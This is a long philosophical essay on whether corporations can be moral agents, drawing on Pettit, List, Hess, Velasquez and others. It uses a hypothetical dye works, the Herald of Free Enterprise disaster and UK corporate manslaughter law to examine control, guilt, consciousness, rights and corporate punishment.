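Suppose Ruth manages the Monday night shift at the dye works and sends the waste to the treatment plant, as the board's policy requires. If she had been ill, her deputy would have done the same. If she had opened the sluice instead, an alarm would have sounded and the compliance officer would have closed it. The waste therefore gets treated whoever is on duty, because of what the board decided and how the company enforces it. If the board enforced a policy of secret dumping just as thoroughly, the company would have the same control over the dumping.

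Suppose the board pins its policy to the canteen wall, installs no alarm and pays bonuses only for output. Ruth still treats the waste because she is conscientious, but the Tuesday manager empties it into the river. The company has judged the discharge wrong but has no reliable way to act on that judgement, so it fails the third condition. It may still be to blame for installing no alarm and rewarding only output, if it could have chosen otherwise. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control over the car, but he may be to blame for setting out exhausted.

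Pettit's answer works better for the staff than for the board. If the present directors vote against the policy, no others are available to vote for it in their place. If each director could have voted either way, a critic can still argue that the directors, not the company, controlled the decision. Pettit's answer would apply to the board only if something about the company made the decision likely whoever the directors were. Long-standing policies might do this, or a rule that makes directors reconsider any decision that conflicts with an earlier one.

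### Velasquez's two arguments

Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, tries to show that the case for corporate moral agency fails before the question of control arises. He traces a central argument for it to a mistake connected with the fallacy of division, which is the error of assuming that whatever is true of a whole must be true of its parts. The argument he opposes has roughly this form:

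1. Some things are true of a corporation that are not true of any of its members.
2. If something is true of a group and not of any of its members, the group is a separate individual.
3. A corporation is therefore a separate individual, which can act and deserve blame in its own right.

The second premise is mistaken. A heap of sand can weigh a tonne although no grain does, yet the heap is only the grains taken together. Someone who expects every feature of a whole to show up in its parts may suppose that a feature that doesn't must belong to something else.

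This is a good objection to some quick arguments for corporate agency, such as the argument that a company must be an agent in its own right because it outlives its staff. It is weaker against Pettit's argument. He argues that a group can hold a judgement that no member shares, and also that, unlike a heap of sand, it can keep its judgements consistent with one another and act on them.

Velasquez's other argument applies to Pettit too. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarises the distinction behind it, between intrinsic intentions and "as if" intentions. With its assumption about responsibility written out, the argument is as follows:

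1. An agent is morally responsible for an action only if the action originates in an intention that the agent literally has.
2. Only something with a conscious mind literally has intentions.
3. A corporation has no conscious mind.
4. A corporation therefore has intentions only in an "as if" sense, and is not morally responsible for anything.

People can ascribe "as if" intentions descriptively or prescriptively. A descriptive ascription draws an analogy with human beings, as when someone says that a thermostat wants the room to be warmer. A prescriptive one, which is common in law, requires everyone to treat a thing as if it had intentions. For instance, a statute might count a company as intending whatever its directors intend.

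Velasquez also holds that corporate acts always originate in members, although the corporation shapes their intentions, and that individual members are always causally responsible for those acts. Pettit can agree that members cause every corporate act, since that is close to the first premise of the control argument. Their important disagreement is over whether only conscious minds have intentions. On List's definition of an intentional agent, a state is a goal if it functions as one, and a company could have such states without being conscious. Velasquez can respond that having such a state isn't enough for blame, but then he needs to explain why blame requires consciousness, and calling the company's intentions "as if" intentions does not explain this.

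### Rönnegard's shorter argument

Rönnegard (2013), in *How Autonomy Alone Debunks Corporate Moral Agency*, credits Velasquez with important work but proposes a simpler refutation. He thinks that a moral agent must be able to intend, able to act and autonomous, and that the last of these is enough to rule corporations out. In outline:

1. A corporation can bear moral responsibility separately from its members only if it has intentions that are independent of theirs.
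2. A corporation's intentions always depend on what its members intend and on the procedures they follow.
3. A corporation therefore cannot bear moral responsibility separately from its members.

His later chapter, *Summary of Why Corporate Moral Agency Is a Fallacy*, explains the first premise using the relation between a principal and an agent who acts on the principal's behalf. Ruth acts for the dye works when she runs the night shift. The dye works can be the principal that directs her, and so be responsible for what she does, only if it has intentions of its own. If its intentions are only those of the directors, then the directors are directing her.

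The argument depends on what "independent" means. If corporate intentions must be able to exist without anything that members think or do, no corporation can have such intentions. But a person's intentions depend on her brain cells in the same way, and people do not usually excuse her for that reason. If the intentions need only differ from those of every member, the three employees who gave up their pay rise are already an example.

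Rönnegard has a good reply to the comparison with brain cells. The members of a company, unlike brain cells, can deliberate and deserve blame, so the responsibility that people assign to the company could belong to its members instead. His opponents therefore have to show that the company can make a difference that its members' separate choices do not fully explain.

### Commitments that nobody holds

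The philosopher Kendy Hess argues that corporations act from their own "actional springs", Ishtiyaque Haji's phrase for the attitudes from which an agent's actions flow, and from their own mechanisms for responding to reasons. She is answering the suspicion that corporations are "puppets, dancing on strings controlled by external forces" (quoted in List, 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*). Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, likewise write that a collective counts as an agent only if it can act on beliefs, desires and intentions of its own. Hess finds these in a corporation's commitments, which need not be the commitments of any member.

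For example, the dye works might be committed to never missing a delivery date. The founder promised this to an important customer, and over the next forty years the company built its training, bonuses and production schedule around it. None of the present staff made the promise. The sales director thinks it costs too much, the works manager thinks it is dangerous, and each supposes that the others want to keep it. When a new manager tries to stop production to repair a leaking tank, she finds that the schedule leaves no time for repairs. The company's commitment is directing her work, even though nobody now in the company intends it to.

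The example also suggests how a company could control its board, because new directors inherit commitments that make some decisions much more likely than others. But such a commitment may count against the company's autonomy. If the dye works would keep to its delivery dates even after engineers had warned that the tank would burst, it would resemble a person with an obsession, and Pettit says obsessions can deprive someone of autonomy. Hess needs commitments that no member holds but that the company can revise when it has reason to. A company that regularly reviews its policies and changes them in response to accidents and complaints could have such commitments.

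### Can a company have free will?

List's case for corporate freedom does not depend on commitments of this kind. He holds that an entity has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over what it does. *Can AI systems have free will?* is mostly about computer systems, but at the end he argues that these conditions also apply to corporations, as he had in an earlier article on group agents.

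List argues that a company can meet the second condition even if the state of each director's brain on the morning of the meeting settled how he or she would vote. He thinks that what is possible depends on the level at which one describes a system. Only one outcome was possible given every detail of the directors' brains, but both treating the waste and dumping it were possible given only the company's goals, information and resources. He thinks that the second description is the relevant one when the best explanation of a system's behaviour presents it as choosing between options. He defends human free will in the same way, so anyone who thinks that determinism in the brain removes a person's freedom will reject the argument for people as well as for companies.

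Causal control requires two counterfactual claims to be true, which in the case of the dye works are as follows:

1. If the company had not adopted its policy on waste, the waste would have gone into the river.
2. If it had adopted the policy in other similar circumstances, for example with a different shift manager, the waste would still have been treated.

Both are plausible when the company has alarms and deputies. By the same test, Ruth's intention does not explain why the river stayed clean, because somebody else would have made sure the waste was treated if she had not intended to treat it. Her intention explains why she was the one who sent the waste to the plant. This supports Pettit's division of responsibility, and his rejection of the premise that either the group or the individual can be in control, but not both. When the policy is only a notice on the canteen wall, Ruth's intention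 does explain why the river stays clean on Monday.

List does not attribute free will to everything that can be described as choosing. A chess computer picks the move with the highest score, but one can describe it just as well as a mechanism that goes from each board position to the next, so he thinks attributing free will to it would be over-interpretation. The same might apply to a firm that did nothing except maximise profit. List also denies that free will is sufficient for moral responsibility. He thinks great apes probably have free will, although they largely lack the capacity for moral thought. A company with free will would therefore still have to meet Pettit's condition of value judgement to be morally responsible.

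### Four kinds of autonomy

The two sides can agree about most of what happens at the dye works and still disagree about whether it is autonomous, because they define autonomy differently. For Pettit, it means that the company's view on a question need not follow from its members' views on that question. For Hess, it means that the company acts on its own commitments and in response to reasons, wherever those commitments came from. List's conditions require a choice between options and control over the result. Rönnegard requires intentions independent enough to make the company, rather than its members, the source of what it does. A company could be autonomous in the first three senses but not in Rönnegard's.

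Some organisations could meet stricter standards than Pettit's. The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum, discussed in *Persons, Agents, and Machines* (Lampert, 2021), argues that a government can be a free moral agent but that most states will not qualify. Harry Frankfurt, who wrote about individuals, thought that acting freely involves acting on desires that one wants to be moved by. A company might do something comparable if it noticed that its bonus scheme was undermining its policy on waste and changed the scheme for that reason.

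Rönnegard's sense of autonomy would be too demanding if it required a company to be the ultimate source of its own aims. List points out that nobody would have free will if it required control over everything that shaped their character. But Rönnegard can drop that requirement and keep his point about who else could be blamed. If the board of the dye works knew what the waste would do, voted to dump it and could easily have voted otherwise, calling the company autonomous adds nothing to what the directors already have to answer for. His objection is much weaker when the tank bursts after forty years of a delivery policy that no one now at the company chose, and that each manager had reason to think the others wanted.

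## Does a moral agent have to feel anything?

Pettit's conditions for moral responsibility concern judgement and control, and feeling is not among them. Suppose the dye works finds that its waste has killed the fish, votes to accept the blame and pays the fishermen. Some of the directors may lie awake over it, but the company does not. A person who did all this and felt nothing would seem to lack something, and some philosophers think that what she lacks is essential to moral agency. Their argument is as follows:

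1. A moral agent must be capable of guilt and indignation.
2. Guilt and indignation are feelings.
3. Organisations feel nothing.
4. Organisations are therefore not moral agents.

The first premise comes from work on reactive attitudes that the philosopher P. F. Strawson began in 1962. People who express indignation want the wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong. Guilt is that acknowledgement, so an agent incapable of guilt could never properly respond to them. Paul Russell, whom Björnsson and Hess quote, compares such an agent to a person who cannot feel fear. She may know that a cliff edge is dangerous, but the knowledge does not hold her back as it would anyone else. An agent without guilt might likewise know that it had done wrong and treat this as just another fact.

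### What guilt does

Björnsson and Hess accept for the sake of argument that moral agents need something like guilt. But they think that only what guilt does matters for moral agency, not how it feels. A guilty person believes that she is to blame for something bad because she showed ill will or too little regard for others. Her attention stays on it. She is ready to compensate the victims, change her ways and put up with treatment that she would otherwise find disrespectful. At least some of this comes from recognising that she did wrong, rather than from calculating that remorse will benefit her.

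They argue that a company can have a state with the same effects, which they call a moral equivalent of guilt. In their example, Acme, a chemicals manufacturer, makes a large profit from a new line of steel additives. A competitor, B-Corp, accuses it of polluting the river beside its plant. A quick investigation suggests the accusation may be right, and Acme's board votes unanimously to accept responsibility. Acme then reprimands the managers behind the new line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and starts the expensive work of assessing the damage. Many employees become more careful without deciding to, and their colleagues encourage it until it becomes normal. All this could happen even if no employee privately believed Acme had done anything wrong.

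Then a fuller investigation finds that the pollution came from B-Corp's own plant. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers how to retaliate. The proposed retaliation gets harsher as B-Corp keeps denying everything. People's indignation follows the same course, growing when the wrongdoer admits nothing and easing when he shows guilt.

Guilt also hurts, and indignant people often want it to. Björnsson and Hess deny that moral agency requires pain, but they offer a substitute for it. Once Acme has resolved to change its values, its old habits get in the way, causing a disruptive conflict that it is motivated to avoid. This substitute is not very convincing, because a company that replaces its accounting software also goes through months of unwelcome disruption, and no victim would think that was what the company deserved for wronging them. They do better to argue that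 an agent that attends to its wrongs and is moved to repair them is a fit target for indignation, whether or not it suffers.

They conclude that if a company can have beliefs because it has states that function as beliefs, it can have guilt for the same reason. Someone who finds corporate guilt absurd can use the same reasoning to conclude that companies never had beliefs either. Accepting the beliefs but rejecting the guilt is harder, because one then has to explain what the feeling would add to a company that already did everything else a guilty agent does.

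### Remorse and public relations

Companies have an obvious motive to look sorry. Much of what Acme does, such as making highly publicised donations, is what a public relations firm would advise. Björnsson and Hess reply that Acme may compensate its victims because its settled view is that anyone who causes harm should do so, even at a cost. It does not matter if Acme first adopted that view to protect its image. Human guilt may also have developed because it was useful, but people who apologise are not usually calculating.

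Whether a company has something like guilt therefore depends on what motivates it now, which we can test by asking what it would have done if showing remorse had brought it no benefit. Suppose two dye works each kill the fish in a river, and both apologise, compensate the fishermen and rewrite their rules on waste. At the first, the communications director suggested an apology after a newspaper ran the story, the lawyers chose the smallest payment likely to end the coverage, and nobody has read the new rules since. At the second, an engineer found the dead fish before any outsider did. The company's rules required her to report them and the board to tell the fishermen, who could never have traced the waste themselves. A year later, the works manager lost his bonus for breaking the new rules. Only the second company has anything like guilt, even though the two letters of apology might be identical.

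Real cases are less clear. In 2017 security officers seriously injured David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, while dragging him off a United Airlines flight. Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm report in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons* that the airline first tried to blame him, which caused a surge of public anger, and that a communications specialist described its later apology as "through-gritted-teeth". They contrast this with Coca-Cola, whose chief executive admitted fault and promised more transparency in 2015 after criticism of the company's approach to obesity research. But both companies faced bad publicity, so neither apology shows what the company would have done without it.

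The philosopher David Shoemaker thinks that if a wrongdoer cannot feel pain, the victim can never be sure that the apology is sincere. In his view, angry blame is a demand for remorse, which is a painful grasp of what one did from the victim's perspective. Morrison and colleagues reply that nobody has direct access to another person's feelings, so victims always have to rely on credible signals, such as a blush, which is hard to fake. Companies cannot blush, but they can let an outside inspector into their plants or commit themselves to payments that they cannot later withdraw. The same problem arises when a company wants moral credit for its good works, which Rozeboom (2025) discusses together with reputation washing in *Corporate Sincerity*.

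### Kant's demand

Followers of Immanuel Kant have another reason to think that moral agents must be conscious. For Kant, a moral agent acts on general principles, or maxims, and rejects any maxim it could not will everyone to follow. Doing this seems to require consciousness. But Hess argues in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) that corporations can be Kantian moral agents without being conscious.

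The board of the dye works might write down the maxim that it will discharge waste wherever the fine is cheaper than treatment. It might then ask what would happen if every factory did the same, realise that none would have clean water, and strike the maxim out. The minutes would record each step, and none of the steps requires the company to experience anything. The directors are conscious, and a Kantian could say that they did the reflecting. That reopens the dispute about whose judgement it was, but it does not show that the company needs a consciousness besides theirs.

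Kant also thought that a morally good act must come from respect for the moral law, and he called this respect a feeling, though one that reason produces. If the requirement means that an agent should act from duty without needing fear or profit as a motive, it closely resembles the requirement that guilt must not be merely strategic, and a company could meet both in the same way.

### Answering a demand

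Things that are not agents can do people just as much harm as a company can, but only a moral agent can wrong them, as LeBar (2019) points out. Morrison and colleagues base their account of moral agency on what happens when victims complain of such wrongs. They draw on the philosopher Stephen Darwall. A board that reads the fishermen's letter only as a sign that they might sue does not recognise their authority, and neither does one that stops the dumping merely because pollution is bad in general. The board must treat their demand as a reason because it comes from them. Morrison and colleagues call this ability second-personal competence, and they set three conditions for a company to have it:

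- Attitude: other people must be able to form reactive attitudes towards the company.
- Address: by expressing these attitudes to the company, people must be able to start a dialogue with it.
- Authority: the company must be able to accept others as sources of moral reasons, consider its own conduct from their standpoint, and then either justify itself or make amends.

The second condition is demanding because speaking to a company, unlike speaking to a person, requires a forum, such as a complaints form, a court or a social media site. On this account, everyone needs access to at least one forum, if only through a representative, and the company needs a formal process that brings what people say there to its decision-makers. Hiring somebody to read angry tweets is not enough. The account also implies that a government weakens the case for regarding companies as moral agents when it blocks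 social media or undermines campaign groups, and that a secret society is not a moral agent, because nobody outside it can address it. This last implication is hard to accept, since a hermit whom no letter can reach is still a moral agent. It seems more natural to say that the secret society escapes blame than to say that it is not a fit target for blame.

Morrison and colleagues illustrate a failure to meet the third condition with an imagined charity, ImpactCo, which runs schools in poor countries and learns that a member of staff has sexually abused pupils. It weighs justice for the children against the donations it would lose, and covers up the abuse. ImpactCo can reason about its goals and even revise them, but its culture allows it to consider the victims only as a threat to its mission. Morrison and colleagues conclude that it is not a moral agent. They also say that a company which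 always justifies itself by profit may either lack the ability to recognise other people's authority, as a psychopath does, or have the ability and not use it. In the second case, the company is a moral agent that behaves badly. Outsiders may find it very hard to tell which kind of company they are dealing with.

None of the three conditions mentions feeling, but the question of whether it matters comes up under the first. Amy Sepinwall argues that people blame in order to make the wrongdoer feel guilty, and that a company is therefore an unsuitable target even if it is a moral agent. Morrison and colleagues answer that the emotions that matter are those of the people who blame, provided that nothing about the target makes these emotions inappropriate. Esade's *The blame game* describes a procedure that Mota and Morrison later built on this idea. The procedure is to find out whether people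 respond emotionally to what an organisation did, then check whether the response persists after a close examination of how the organisation works internally. But two people could learn from the same examination that nothing in the company feels guilt, and one could stay angry while the other's anger fades as it would towards a machine. They could not use the procedure to decide which reaction is appropriate unless they already knew whether feeling matters.

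### Companies as zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves exactly like one but has no experiences. It cries out when it stubs its toe and takes more care next time, but feels no pain. David Chalmers made zombies famous because, if they are even conceivable, a complete description of how a being functions seems to leave out whether it feels anything.

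In *Zombies Incorporated*, Leffler argues that companies resemble zombies. He holds that a mental state must be something its owner could experience, even if it is sometimes unconscious. Since a company can't experience anything, its supposed beliefs and goals only mimic mental states. This is close to Velasquez's view that companies have intentions only in an "as if" sense, but Leffler draws a milder conclusion. He grants that his argument mostly doesn't affect whether companies are moral agents, because a zombie might have the abilities that blame requires. He doubts that actual companies always have these abilities, and suggests that when they don't, people may blame them as a bluff, hoping they will behave better later, much like the parents in Pettit's example of the teenage party.

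The zombie comparison leaves open whether blame requires experience. If you found out that a colleague who had been stealing from you was a zombie, you might feel foolish for having resented a mechanism. Or you might think your resentment was still justified, because the zombie had recognised the money as yours, understood your complaints and gone on stealing. The case for blaming most companies is also weaker than the case for blaming the zombie, which by definition has every human ability except experience. Björnsson and Hess admit that not every company has the mechanisms they describe at Acme, and that some have them only to a small degree.

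### Is the United States conscious?

Nearly everyone in this dispute assumes that organisations feel nothing. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that materialists, who think the mind is wholly a product of how matter is organised, are not entitled to assume this, because if materialism is true, "the United States is probably conscious". Materialists need a criterion for consciousness that small mammals meet and that does not exclude intelligent aliens merely because their bodies are unlike ours. A plausible criterion would require complex exchanges of information, self-monitoring and flexible responses to the environment. The United States has all of these, so a criterion broad enough to include rabbits and aliens probably includes it too.

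Many people find it incredible that a group could be conscious, but that is weak evidence against it because, as Bryce Huebner observes, it is just as hard to imagine how a mass of neurons could be conscious. One study found participants much less willing to attribute conscious feelings to groups than intentions, but Huebner and two colleagues found that this reluctance varies somewhat between cultures.

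List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, tries to answer Schwitzgebel with a theory of consciousness. He first separates awareness from experience. An organisation can be aware in the sense that it can hold, use and report information, as the FBI does in an investigation. Whether being the FBI feels like anything is a separate question, which he addresses using integrated information theory. According to this theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and others, a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another.

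The theory's measure of this dependence is called Φ (phi). In the simplified version that List uses, one divides the system's components into two sets, A and B. One fixes the starting state of A, lets the starting state of B vary at random, and measures how unpredictable A's next state becomes:

EI(B→A) = H(Y_A | X_A)

Here X_A is the starting state of A, Y_A is its next state, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. If B makes no difference to A, the result is zero. One then calculates EI(A→B) in the same way and adds the two. The total depends on how the system is divided. Φ is the total for the division whose total is lowest relative to the size of its smaller set.

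Two lamps that switch on and off independently of each other have a Φ of zero. If instead each lamp copies the other's last state, each depends on the other for one bit, and Φ is 2. If a hundred lamps form a ring and each copies the neighbour on its left, cutting the ring into two halves of fifty separates only one lamp in each half from the lamp it copies, so Φ is still only 2. A large system with many connections can therefore have a very low Φ.

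List thinks that organisations are like the ring because their departments depend much more on what happens inside them than on each other. Individual brains also do most of an organisation's information processing, and the links between people add only a moderate amount. He also argues that if part of a board behaved at random, the rest would carry on in a fairly orderly way. This last reason is doubtful, since directors who responded sensibly to their colleagues' behaviour would depend on them a good deal. But the other two make it plausible that a company's Φ is far below a mouse's. Tononi and Christof Koch add a postulate that where one system contains another, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. On that rule, the employees' consciousness would rule out the company's. Schwitzgebel rejects the postulate, and List does not rely on it.

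Nobody has calculated Φ for a company, and the theory is controversial. Its supporters say it could explain why the cerebral cortex seems to produce consciousness when the cerebellum, which has more neurons, does not. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a number-crunching system that would have an enormous Φ, though hardly anyone would believe it was conscious. List replies that he needs only the weaker claim that there is no high level of consciousness without a high Φ. Kramer (2021), in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, objects that List dismisses group consciousness too quickly, because groups could in principle integrate information to the required degree. List accepts that this could happen in science fiction, so their disagreement may not concern any existing company. The third premise of the argument from feeling is probably true of existing companies,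 but the best argument for it depends on a theory that may be wrong.

### Do companies have moral claims of their own?

Critics of French's early view objected that if companies are moral persons, they should have the rights of persons, and it would be absurd to give a company the vote. John Hasnas revived the objection against Pettit in 2018. Many people think that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a say in choosing it, and if companies are agents of the kind Pettit describes, these decisions affect them too. Hasnas leaves it open whether this is a reason to reject Pettit's theory or to give companies the vote.

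List and Garthoff avoid the problem by denying that every moral agent is a moral patient. Silver, in *Can a Corporation Be Worthy of Moral Consideration?* (2019), accepts instead that companies are both. According to Leffler, Silver considers the properties that philosophers have thought sufficient for moral standing, including having goals, so that things can go well or badly for one, and being able to reason, to care and to feel pleasure or pain. He argues that companies have several of these properties, or at least that we lack good reason to deny it. He urges caution even about feeling, because people are bad at imagining minds very different from their own and the moral stakes are high. But he does not conclude that companies should vote. A company may have no interest in life or liberty as people understand them, and may care more about the security of its assets.

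Leffler replies that companies have a lower standing than people, not just different interests. He imagines a president who has to settle a wage dispute. A pay rise would satisfy the workers' desires as much as a refusal would satisfy the companies' desire to invest, and either decision would have the same long-run effects on everybody else. Most people would side with the workers. This is hard for Silver to explain, because the example concerns something the companies themselves want. Leffler concludes that companies matter at most in the way that an old monument might, so human interests determine how to treat them. He adds that giving companies too much protection is also risky, since they could use it to harm beings that certainly feel.

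List concludes, as he and Pettit had argued before, that companies can be responsible for what they do and still have only those rights that benefit individuals. The powers to hire staff and own buildings clearly benefit individuals, but political speech is a harder case. In its *Citizens United* decision of 2010, the United States Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to corporate spending on election campaigns, and critics, including President Obama, said this damaged democracy. On List's approach, whether the dye works may pay for a candidate's advertisements depends on how that would affect citizens, not on whether the company wants to do it.

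## Who should answer when an organisation does wrong?

Even if a company is fit for blame, it might be better to blame its managers, or to make it pay for the damage without blaming it. Pettit argues for blaming the company as well, drawing on the 1987 capsizing of a British ferry. That disaster also did much to shape modern English law on companies that kill people.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

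On 6 March 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with 459 passengers and 80 crew, according to the UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*. The bow doors, through which vehicles drove aboard, were still open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* now puts the death toll at 193, five more than the official inquiry confirmed.

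The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who should have made sure they were closed, left for the bridge too early. The bosun saw the open doors but did not think that closing them was part of his duties. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and nobody told him they were open. The company's standing orders told him to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless somebody reported a problem.

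The inquiry, under Mr Justice Sheen, found the captain, the chief officer and the assistant bosun at fault, but traced the underlying faults to the company's management. Sheen wrote that "from top to bottom the body corporate was infected with the disease of sloppiness". The company's ships had sailed with open doors before, and when captains asked for a warning light on the bridge, managers ashore treated the request as a joke.

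Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. In 1990 the judge ruled that a company could commit this crime, but he later directed the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals. The prosecution dropped its case against the other two. Manslaughter requires a guilty state of mind, and Green recalls in *The story of corporate manslaughter* that a Lord Chancellor had declared in 1915 that a corporation "has no mind of its own". English courts therefore convicted a company only if one person senior enough to count as its directing mind was guilty. Prosecutors could not add together the lapses of several people, and they could not prove that any sufficiently senior person had recklessly ignored an obvious risk.

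This rule made small companies much easier to convict than large ones. In 1994, an English court convicted a company of manslaughter for the first time, after four teenagers drowned on one of its canoe trips. The company was a small activity business whose managing director ran it himself.

### The 2007 Act and its record

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, in force since April 2008, created an offence that only organisations can commit. Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) explains that prosecutors must prove that the organisation owed the dead person a duty of care, that it grossly breached that duty, that the breach caused or contributed to the death, and that the way senior management ran its activities was a substantial element in the breach. Mondaq's *Corporate Manslaughter* adds that prosecutors can now combine the shortcomings of several managers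 and employees. The jury may also consider whether attitudes and accepted practices within the organisation encouraged the failure. These rules fit the *Herald* case closely, and a prosecution of the ferry company under the Act would have had a much better chance of success.

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* lists 40 prosecutions between 2011 and 2023, with 29 guilty verdicts and 11 acquittals. *Deadly oversight* (Holder, 2024) reports that a later reply to the safety campaigner Mick Holder raised the number of guilty verdicts to 32. These figures are probably too low for the United Kingdom as a whole. Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* (2017) counted 25 convicted companies by April 2017, whereas the prosecutors' table shows only 21 guilty verdicts by the end of that year. Part of the difference may be that the Crown Prosecution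 Service does not handle cases in Northern Ireland. Convictions have continued since 2024. UK Athletics pleaded guilty over the death of a Paralympian, and in 2026 a court fined a guttering firm £450,000 after one of its engineers was electrocuted.

Campaigners had expected about 45 cases a year, and the legal database Lexis+ mentions projections of 10 to 12. Holder thinks the Act failed by design, because it exempts directors and in practice catches only "business minnows". The legal scholar Roper says it is unfair to call the Act a failure, and attributes the shortage of cases mainly to the complex enforcement environment, not to the requirement to prove senior management's involvement. Enforcement is slow. Four demolition workers died when part of Didcot power station collapsed in February 2016, and prosecutors took until December 2026 to charge two companies and five people, according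 to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Two companies and five people charged in connection with Didcot Power Station*. But nobody knows how many deaths at work would meet the Act's test if prosecutors investigated them all thoroughly, so we can't tell from the low number of cases who is right.

Under section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since June, an organisation also commits an offence whenever a senior manager commits one while acting within the scope of their authority. Kingsley Napley think a company could now be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter because one of its senior managers is. This partly returns to the older idea, because the company's guilt again depends on one person's, but many more people now count as senior enough.

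### Does blaming individuals leave a gap?

A responsibility gap, as philosophers use the term, arises when serious harm is done and no individual is blameworthy enough to answer for it. The term also covers harm done by automated systems. Pettit thinks the *Herald* shows how an organisation can create such a gap. Each person may have an excuse, such as pressure from above, ignorance of what colleagues had left undone, or the fact that their own lapse would have been harmless if everyone else had done their jobs. A dozen lapses may each deserve a reprimand without making anyone guilty of killing 193 people. Pettit argues that if only individuals can be blamed, no one fully answers for the loss of the ship.

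He adds that directors who learned that blame stops at individuals could divide up tasks and information so that nobody knew or did enough to be seriously guilty. A board that prefers not to hear about safety problems will get the same protection without planning it. According to Holder, John Rimington, who ran Britain's Health and Safety Executive, said in 1990 that courts had trouble "connecting top executives to the blood on the shopfloor".

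Individualists reply that someone was always negligent in designing or tolerating the structure. *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law* (Caulfield and Laufer, 2019) recounts an exchange in which the philosopher Jan Edward Garrett made a version of this reply to Patricia Werhane, an early defender of corporate moral agency. Garrett accepted that juries may be reluctant to convict managers whose faults were not vicious or intentional. He thought this only meant that a company's legal liability cannot always be passed on to individuals in practice, and that its moral responsibility could still be divided among them in principle.

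The *Herald* case supports Garrett more than Pettit's use of it suggests. Just before his line about sloppiness, Sheen wrote that everyone concerned in management, from the directors to the junior superintendents, was at fault. Particular managers read the requests for a warning light and dismissed them. There was a gap in legal responsibility because the criminal law required proof of recklessness by one very senior person, but it doesn't follow that the gap in moral responsibility was as large. In other cases there is no gap. After two workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed at a company called Greenfeeds, a court in 2022 fined the company £2 million and imprisoned a senior manager for 13 years for gross negligence manslaughter.

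The individualist reply is weaker when the people who built the structure have left, as at the dye works, where the delivery policy allowed no time to repair the leaking tank. The present managers could have questioned the policy, so they are somewhat negligent, but their negligence may be slight compared with the harm from the burst tank. An individualist can insist that somebody must have been seriously at fault, but in this case that would only be an assumption.

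A responsibility gap alone is no reason to blame a company. A driver who glances at a road sign for a second may kill a child, and people may have to accept that nobody is guilty in proportion to the loss. Gaps can also arise when several organisations are involved. Prosecutors are considering charges over the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people, and Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial* cites the number of potential defendants and the complex chains of responsibility as obstacles. If each firm's share of the fault turned out to be small, nobody would fill the gap by blaming the construction industry, which is not an agent. Pettit therefore needs his separate argument that companies are fit to be blamed. If that argument succeeds, the gap gives people a reason to blame them.

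### What blaming a company might achieve

Pettit offers two regulatory reasons for holding companies responsible, of which deterrence is the more familiar. If a conviction costs a company money and damages its reputation, its directors have a reason to find out whether the doors are shut, even when none of them would face trial. There is also less incentive to spread tasks around until no individual is guilty, because doing so does not protect the company.

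There is little good evidence about how well this works. Kingsley Napley claim that the 2007 Act had a "transformative effect", but they are solicitors who advise companies on this risk, and they give no figures for the effect. Holder notes that deaths of construction workers fell from 151 in 1990 to 51 in a recent year. He partly credits the threat of prison for individual bosses, which supports prosecuting managers. Machinery, regulation and the industry also changed over those three decades. A firm that treats fines as prices will respond to their size and likelihood, whether or not they come with blame.

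Pettit's other reason is that treating a poorly organised company as responsible may help it become responsible, as with the parents and the teenage party. The ferry company had no reliable way to get its captains' warnings to anyone who would act on them. If outsiders tell the company that it ought to have listened, its directors have to decide who will listen in future, and members and shareholders may start to press for checks they had never thought were their business.

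Believing something can help make it true in this way. Caulfield and Laufer give the example of a formula for pricing options, which became accurate on the Chicago exchange only after traders started using it. But the developmental reason does not fit ordinary punishment very well. Parents who are unsure whether their son could have controlled his friends might make him clean the house, but they would be wrong to punish him as severely as someone who plainly could have controlled them. Likewise, supervision and compulsory reform seem more suitable than a manslaughter conviction for a company that could not yet respond to moral reasons.

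### Who bears the punishment?

In *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, the legal philosopher John Hasnas argues that even if companies can bear moral responsibility, no one should attribute it to them. He thinks that doing so achieves nothing desirable that people could not achieve otherwise, and is incompatible with the basic values of a liberal society.

The second claim rests on who is harmed by the punishment. Suppose a court fines the dye works £2 million for a death. Its shareholders, including a pension fund that bought shares last month, lose money. If the company then closes a workshop, thirty people who had nothing to do with the death lose their jobs. A liberal society is supposed to punish people only for what they did themselves, and Hasnas regards corporate punishment as punishing some people for the wrongs of others.

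Defenders of corporate punishment answer that all punishment hurts bystanders. Courts send burglars to prison even though their children suffer. The comparison is imperfect because the burglar suffers too. If companies feel nothing, a fine hurts only human beings, many of them innocent. List's view that companies are moral agents but not moral patients therefore strengthens Hasnas's objection. However, civil damages fall on the same shareholders and employees, and hardly anybody thinks that is a reason to deny victims compensation. Hasnas can reply that compensation gives victims what they are owed, while a fine goes to the state and adds a further loss. That difference is real, but it leaves room for fines that deter, since shareholders who gain from savings on safety can hardly complain if the law removes the gain.

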